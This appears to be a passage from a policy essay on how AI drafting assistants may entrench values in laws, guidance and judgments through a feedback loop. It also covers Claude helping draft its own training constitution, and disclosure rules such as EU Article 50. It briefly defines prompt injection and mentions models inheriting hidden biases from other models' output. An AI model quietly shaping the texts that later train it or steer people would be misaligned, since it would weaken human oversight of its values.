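Put positions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means that a benefits office should put claimants' security first and 100 means that it should put saving money first. Let $H$ be the people's position, $M$ the models' position and $D$ the position of the documents they write together. If models contribute a share $a$ of each document's position, then

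$$D=(1-a)H+aM.$$

After each round, people move a fraction $c$ of the way towards the documents, and new models move a fraction $b$ of the way:

$$H_{\text{new}}=H+ca(M-H),\qquad M_{\text{new}}=M+b(1-a)(H-M).$$

The gap between people and models shrinks every round, but the sum $b(1-a)H+caM$ stays the same, because the changes in its two terms cancel out. When the two positions finally meet, the models' starting view therefore has the weight

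$$\frac{ca}{ca+b(1-a)}.$$

Suppose people start at 0 and models at 100, with $a=0.3$, $c=0.5$ and $b=0.1$. The first documents are at 30. People move halfway there, to 15, while the models move only a tenth of the way, to 93. After many rounds, both settle at 68. The models contributed 30% of each document but determined 68% of the outcome, because people moved toward the documents faster than the models did. If the models learn as quickly as people do ($b=0.5$), their starting view determines only 30% of the outcome.

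The choice of $c$ matters just as much. People probably don't move halfway towards an official document each time they read one. With $c=0.05$ and $b=0.5$, the models' starting view would get only 4%. Nobody has measured any of these fractions for a real institution, so the toy model can't predict how much influence assistants will have. But it shows that a small share of the drafting doesn't guarantee a small long-run influence.

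### Why agreement is not yet lock-in

In the toy model, people and AI models stay at 68 only because nothing pushes them away. Suppose a scandal over patients who lost their benefits suddenly moves people 30 points towards protecting claimants. People and models will then settle at a new position, so 68 was never locked in. But the slow models pull people most of the way back, and only about 10 of the 30 points last. With the faster models, 21 points last.

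Continuing pressure has a different effect from a single shock. Suppose people and models agree, but dissenters and everyday experience also move people a twentieth of the way towards a new view each round. The table still uses $a=0.3$ and $c=0.5$.

| How fast models learn | Weight of models' starting view | Rounds until people are halfway to the new view |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 14 |
| $b=0.5$ | 30% | 20 |
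| $b=0.1$ | 68% | 39 |
| $b=0$ (models never learn) | 100% | never |

As long as the models learn at all, people eventually reach the new view. The loop only delays them, but the delay could still do a lot of harm if each round lasts several years. If the models never learn, people get only a quarter of the way to the new view. Replacing the models would end even this stall, so lasting lock-in would also require something that prevented replacement or silenced the dissenters.

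Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, found a similar delay in a more detailed model. Each of their simulated users has a personal assistant that learns the user's values and pulls the user back towards what it has learned. Meanwhile, changing conditions move the values that would serve people best. If those values move at a steady speed $v$, the user trails behind by

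$$\frac{v}{w}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $w$ is how fast the user learns from experience, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates. With their default settings, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are equal, so the assistant doubles the delay.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". Users judge the assistant by how well it agrees with them, so they keep relying on it even when both are out of date. In one simulation, after a large, sudden change in conditions, people with weak assistants soon recovered, while those with strong ones stayed badly adapted and kept using them. These assistants preserve the user's own past values rather than a company's, so entrenchment doesn't require a biased developer. But the researchers assume that conditions determine which values are best, which many moral philosophers would dispute.

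Real disagreement may also last longer than either model allows. In the toy model, as in others of its kind, people keep averaging their views and so end up agreeing. Tomašev and colleagues point to a 1990 model by Friedkin and Johnsen in which people keep some attachment to their original opinions and usually continue to disagree. A parliament with organised parties is probably closer to that model than to the toy model.

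### What secrecy adds

The loop could operate even if every document carried a label, but hidden use removes some of the ways people might resist it.

Readers can't discount an influence they don't know about. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, lock-in depends on people treating the LLM as an independent source. Someone who knew that new guidance came partly from the assistant they had already consulted could give it less weight. Labels may not be enough, though, since warning writers about bias did little to protect them from it in the co-writing experiments. People must also obey a labelled law whatever they think of its origin.

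Secrecy can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If ten regulators independently conclude that a medical device is safe, that is strong evidence. But suppose they all used the same assistant, and the correlation between any two of their errors is therefore 0.5. The equivalent number of independent opinions is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of regulators and $\rho$ is the correlation, so the ten opinions count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. A minister who sees ten signatures and no mention of the assistant has no reason to make this correction.

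Developers who want to train on human writing can't easily remove AI-assisted documents if they aren't labelled. A detector will miss some. If 15% of a collection is AI-assisted and the detector catches 70% of that, about 5% of what remains will be AI-assisted, even if the detector never flags human writing by mistake. Checking the documents for slanted content may not solve the problem either. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a model trained on another model's output can inherit that model's biases even when they aren't apparent in the output.

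Disclosing AI assistance can take as little as a footnote. In one, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that they derived their paper's theoretical results with Gemini, Google's own model, and then verified them. Readers can therefore see which results they may want to check.

### When the document trains the model

AI companies also write normative documents for their models. The loop is shortest here, because a model can help write the text that its developer will use to train the next one. Anthropic has said that this happened with the constitution for its assistant Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the acknowledgements, the models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases "provided first-draft text for the authors above". Amanda Askell wrote most of the document. The web version still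 credited Claude models as contributors in late November 2026.

Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. A sentence that Claude drafted for the constitution can therefore influence later versions of Claude without first appearing in a library, in a court or on a web page. Askell and colleagues hope to continue this approach, perhaps with contributions from "the very model being trained on the document".

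Anthropic disclosed that Claude helped draft its constitution, but the acknowledgements don't identify which passages began as Claude's. This makes the direction of influence hard to determine. For instance, Claude overuses the word "genuinely", which is also common in the constitution. Claude may have learned the word from the constitution, put it there, or both. Similarly, if Anthropic trained a Claude model on an earlier draft containing a principle, that model's approval of the principle is little evidence that it is a good one.

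The constitution also contains safeguards against entrenchment. Askell and colleagues expect to revise it, and write that parts of their current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". They want Claude to accept legitimate human correction, to present several sides of contested political questions, and to help people reason well by their own standards. But they want a few prohibitions, such as the one on helping with biological weapons, to hold even against a persuasive argument. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. Anthropic can currently change it at any time, which keeps it revisable but leaves the decision with one company.

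Documents from different institutions can also be connected. Willison (2026) noticed that the constitution's outside reviewers include two Catholic clergymen, Father Brendan McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe. MacAskill and Finnveden also commented on the constitution. Chris Olah, who wrote parts of it, was a guest at the launch of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. If Vatican officials did use Claude for some of the encyclical, clergy had advised on the values of an assistant that later helped to word Church teaching. That would not be improper, but a reader who finds that the two texts agree about AI shouldn't count them as fully independent opinions.

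### Reasons the loop may fail

People read official texts before they approve them, and can remove whatever they disagree with. In the toy model, good review reduces $a$, the models' share. With $c=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, cutting that share from 30% to 5% lowers the weight of the models' starting view from 68% to 21%. But small changes in the same direction can still add up if they keep getting through review.

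Rival models could cancel out one another's biases. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) gives this idea some support. The researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, each copy generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the copies for the next round of training. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models still predicted real Wikipedia text.

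A single model trained on everything did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds. Sixteen models started badly but improved over time. Having several models still helped when Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round. It helped more when they used larger models, although even those were tiny by current standards.

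Predicting Wikipedia is a very different task from preserving a range of moral views. The models also differed because the researchers gave them separate training data, whereas commercial developers train their models on much of the same web data. Competition between companies will protect variety only where their models differ, and the models in the Swedish study differed on only some issues.

Societies can also repeal laws, overrule precedents and elect new governments. This seems to be the best reason to doubt that drafting assistants alone could cause lock-in, because an AI-assisted statute is no harder to repeal than any other. But someone has to want to repeal it, and that person may ask a similar assistant to set out the options. Some institutions can also change their texts more easily than others. A ministry can replace its guidance in a week, while a pope who wants to depart from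 an earlier encyclical has to explain how the new teaching fits with the old.

MacAskill considers the related argument that no influence lasts because history has always been changing. He replies that history could still settle, as a roulette ball does after bouncing unpredictably. The forces he expects to settle it include immortal rulers and AGI that enforces their wishes. Drafting assistants provide neither, so his reply doesn't show that the assistants' influence would last.

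Scribes, clerks and consultants had hidden influence long before AI, and some of their phrases have lasted for centuries. AI assistants differ because many offices use the same few models, and because a new model may be trained partly on its predecessor's output. These differences make shared errors more likely but don't make them permanent.

Assistants might even widen the range of views that officials consider. A junior official with an hour to write a paper can ask for the best case against the minister's plan and get objections that nobody in the office would have raised. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity sometimes rose in their data because people had learned to use the chatbots' versatility better. This would offset the loop across a whole government only if officials routinely asked for opposing views and their assistants offered different ones.

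An assistant that encourages open-mindedness is still promoting particular values. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), also on Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill for favouring open-minded, exploratory values while paying little attention to people who seriously disagree about ends and means. Some religious communities regard certain doctrines as settled, and would see an assistant that kept reopening them as taking a side. Their resistance makes it less likely that one set of values will prevail worldwide, but it also means no default will seem neutral to everyone.

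## Disclosure rules and drafting records

The people who draft a document usually know whether they used an AI assistant and what they asked it to do. If they recorded this at the time, nobody would have to infer it later from dashes and word counts. Several bodies now ask drafters to declare AI use, but most of their rules are advisory, and the main binding one, in the EU, exempts text that a person has properly reviewed.

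### Parliaments and ministries

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (2024), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, makes the clearest request in its guidelines on AI, which it wrote with parliamentary staff. Its *Ethical principles* asks parliaments to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used", to set rules on which uses of AI are allowed in drafting, and to store data for audits.

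The version number is the most useful part of that label. If researchers later find that one version of a model tends to invent article numbers, a parliament could retrieve every document drafted with that version.

The guidelines are not binding, and Suvanto and colleagues found no parliamentary text that disclosed AI use. The guidelines clearly cover motions and committee reports, but it is less clear whether they cover a British minister's written statement, which usually comes from a government department. They also ask for AI use to be labelled without setting a minimum amount, so correcting one comma with a chatbot might count.

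British officials once had similar advice. A January 2024 framework, quoted by Suvanto and colleagues, recommended that they "clearly signpost" content created with generative AI and label it where possible. The UK Government (2025) replaced the framework with an *AI Playbook*, which asks officials to be open about where and how they use AI. Central departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool they use in making decisions. The record describes the tool, so it wouldn't identify the regulations that officials drafted with it.

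In March 2026 a minister was asked what guidance civil servants had on using AI to draft policy advice. She replied that an online AI Knowledge Hub had superseded the Playbook, and mentioned training for over 221,000 civil servants but no rule on disclosure (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The principles that the UK Government lists on the Hub include openness about AI systems, but not the labelling of individual documents.

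Government Communications has its own policy for press officers, last updated in August 2025. Under it, Government Communications requires human oversight of press releases and promises to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. It will declare most other uses of generative AI "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". This is an odd test for transparency because a press office could follow the policy without ever labelling a press release.

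The UK has no legal duty to label AI content, according to RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*, a law firm's summary from spring 2026. But the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information in the UK, says people can request both the prompts and the output when an authority's staff use AI for work, as long as the authority still holds them. This right doesn't extend to individual MPs or to judges' work on cases, and departments can often withhold material about policy they are still forming.

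### Judges

Courts have asked for more disclosure from the people who appear before them than from judges. Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required parties to declare AI-generated content in their filings. The court also publicly promised not to use AI, particularly automated decision-making tools, to make judgments or orders without first consulting the public. That promise doesn't clearly cover a clerk who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph, and it includes no plan to label judgments for AI use.

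Judges in England and Wales received their first AI guidance in the same month. It holds them personally responsible for whatever they publish in their names, including judgments. But it doesn't generally expect them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so they have no duty to disclose how it was written.

The US federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. In October 2025, their administrative director, Robert Conrad, told Senator Grassley that the guidance suggests users consider whether to disclose AI use. A judge can comply by considering disclosure and deciding against it.

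*U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that California's Judicial Council and state bar have issued standards that cover disclosure. Under the council's rule, a court that allows generative AI must have a policy requiring disclosure when a work it gives the public consists entirely of AI output. Adding one human-written sentence would seem to exempt a work from this requirement. Under a separate advisory standard, judges deciding cases are asked only to consider disclosure.

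California judges may have more to fear from failing to check what they sign. Saxena describes a March 2026 ruling that reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. A San Diego judge said the ruling put her colleagues on notice that they could face discipline for signing unchecked AI work. She also said that only 10 to 12% of the 135 judges surveyed in her county replied, and that most were unwilling to discuss AI. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to reveal much about AI use in a court like that.

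### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Under EU law, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter a text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform people about "matters of public interest". Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text of this rule, Article 50 of the AI Act. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to the law firm Cobalt.

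Public authorities have to comply too, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty falls on the institution, not the employee who typed the prompt. National regulators enforce it, except in the EU's own institutions, where the European Data Protection Supervisor does. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies. Nobody has to label text generated before August.

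Under a large exception, a publisher doesn't have to label text that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or quick approval isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if anyone makes a substantive change with AI after the final sign-off. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible, which a signature on an official text already shows.

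It is unclear whether the duty covers statutes and judgments. The Commission counts the administration of justice and public administration as matters of public interest, and treats a text as informing the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. A judgment does that, but its main purpose is to decide a case. The Commission's examples include a storm warning and a company's report to investors, but no statute, regulation or judgment.

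This usually won't matter, because an official text that someone has read properly before signing is exempt. The duty would matter for a text like the opinion that Judge Neals withdrew in New Jersey, which went out before the usual checks. If a European court issued such an opinion today, it would struggle to rely on the exemption, though it could still argue that a judgment isn't meant to inform the public.

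The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as exempt if a human has reviewed the translation itself. A ministry that closely reviews its French text but publishes it alongside a machine translation no one has read would probably have to label the translation.

Readers learn little from a missing label. The drafters may not have used AI, they may have used it for every sentence and reviewed the result, or they may have broken the law. Article 50 gives institutions a reason to review AI text carefully, which may well be more useful than a label, but it won't help anyone measure how much AI text those institutions publish.

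Neither the Commission's guidelines nor the code of practice that accompanies the Act is binding. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that organisations signing the code commit to having a policy on human review and someone with editorial responsibility. To prove its review was real, a ministry would still need evidence such as a dated draft with the reviewer's corrections. Article 50 also requires AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, for instance with a watermark, unless the assistant does only standard editing.

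### One regulation, five kinds of record

A hypothetical housing ministry is drafting a regulation on carbon monoxide alarms in rented homes. One official asks an AI assistant how other countries regulate them, then describes the five schemes it lists in a briefing, in her own words. The assistant has left out a sixth scheme, which lets tenants buy an alarm and deduct the price from their rent. Her colleague asks the assistant whether to exempt landlords who own only one flat. The assistant favours an exemption, he recommends one, and the minister agrees. A ministry lawyer then has the assistant polish the text of the regulation.

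A detector could pick up only the polishing. The table shows what different records would add about the assistant's influence on the wording, the material the officials considered and the position they took.

| Record | Wording | Selection of material | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line label | AI use somewhere | nothing | nothing |
| Statement by task | that the lawyer polished the text | that AI searched foreign schemes | that AI compared the options |
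| Saved prompts and drafts | every change | the five schemes it offered | its advice, before the minister decided |
| Version history | what changed, when and by whom | little | when the exemption first appeared |
| Provider's logs | text sent and returned | the five schemes | its advice |

A task-by-task statement might read: "We used an assistant to survey foreign rules, compare options for small landlords and edit the final text." It takes a minute to write, and a tenants' group can use it to see where to look. But it depends on three people remembering what they did and telling whoever writes the statement, and it can't show that the search missed a foreign scheme.

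Saved prompts come closest to showing that. An auditor who reads the question and the five answers can repeat the search in a library and find the sixth scheme. The auditor can also see whether the official asked a neutral question about small landlords or asked for reasons to exempt them. Even this record wouldn't show what the ministry would have done without the assistant, because the minister may have favoured the exemption for years.

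A version history is better evidence of review. If a 900-word section appears in the file at 16:10 and the responsible official approves it at 16:12, nobody examined its substance. But the history won't show that an official used an AI assistant to search for foreign schemes if she did so in another window and wrote up the results herself.

Logs kept by the AI provider or the ministry's own system can fill gaps that drafters leave in their records, whether by accident or on purpose. These logs won't include anything an official asked on a personal phone, and they may not be kept for long. The Playbook advises logging all prompts as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to make a model misbehave. It also mentions that Azure OpenAI offers "zero-day retention", so a department can choose a system whose provider keeps nothing. Both choices are sensible for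 security, but if the provider keeps nothing and the department has no logs of its own, auditors and archivists will have no logs to examine.

### Candour, clutter and trust

A good drafting record includes the drafter's doubts. The official in the example might have asked the assistant for the weakest point in the ministry's case, and a landlords' association could use the answer against it. Judges guard their deliberations even more closely. If every prompt could become public within weeks, some drafters would stop asking hard questions, or would ask them on their own phones.

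Institutions can reduce this drawback by keeping full records without publishing all of them immediately. A ministry could publish the task-by-task statement and seal the prompts, while letting an auditor compare the two. The auditor could check only a random sample. If 5% of a ministry's statements were false, a sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, since $1-0.95^{60}\approx0.95$. Archivists could open the sealed prompts once the policy was no longer sensitive.

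One-line labels have a different weakness, which gets worse as AI use spreads. If a share $p$ of documents carries a label, the average information in seeing whether a document has one is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half of documents have the label, 0.29 when 95% do, and 0.08 when 99% do. A cautious ministry would label everything, because a needless label costs it nothing and a missing one could bring a complaint. A statement by task would stay informative for longer, because documents would still differ in what the assistant did.

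A label can also reduce trust in its author. In 13 experiments that the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, participants had less trust in people who admitted using AI than in people who said nothing about it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. The participants judged people such as professors and designers, so the size of the effect on a court or ministry is unknown. Support for politicians' use of AI is already weak, however. Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of British respondents did not support members of parliament using AI assistants.

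Disclosing AI use seems to reduce trust partly because readers assume that AI did all the work. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, mainly because they took the label to mean that AI had done everything. A truthful statement that the assistant had only checked the grammar might reduce trust much less.

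Labels also don't necessarily make readers less open to persuasion. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and told some of them that an AI was the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but they were persuaded about as much as people who saw no label. A ministry that labels its explanatory note could lose some trust even though the note persuades readers just as much. The better reason to disclose is that it lets auditors, opponents and later drafters check the work.

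The loss of trust gives drafters a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose an official who is caught hiding it loses twice as much reputation as one who admits it. Hiding it is then the better choice unless the chance of being caught is above one half. If an audit checks only one document in twenty, being caught would have to do twenty times as much damage as admitting it before disclosure became the better choice. Software that saves prompts by default records AI use without relying on officials to disclose it, at least on the ministry's own computers.
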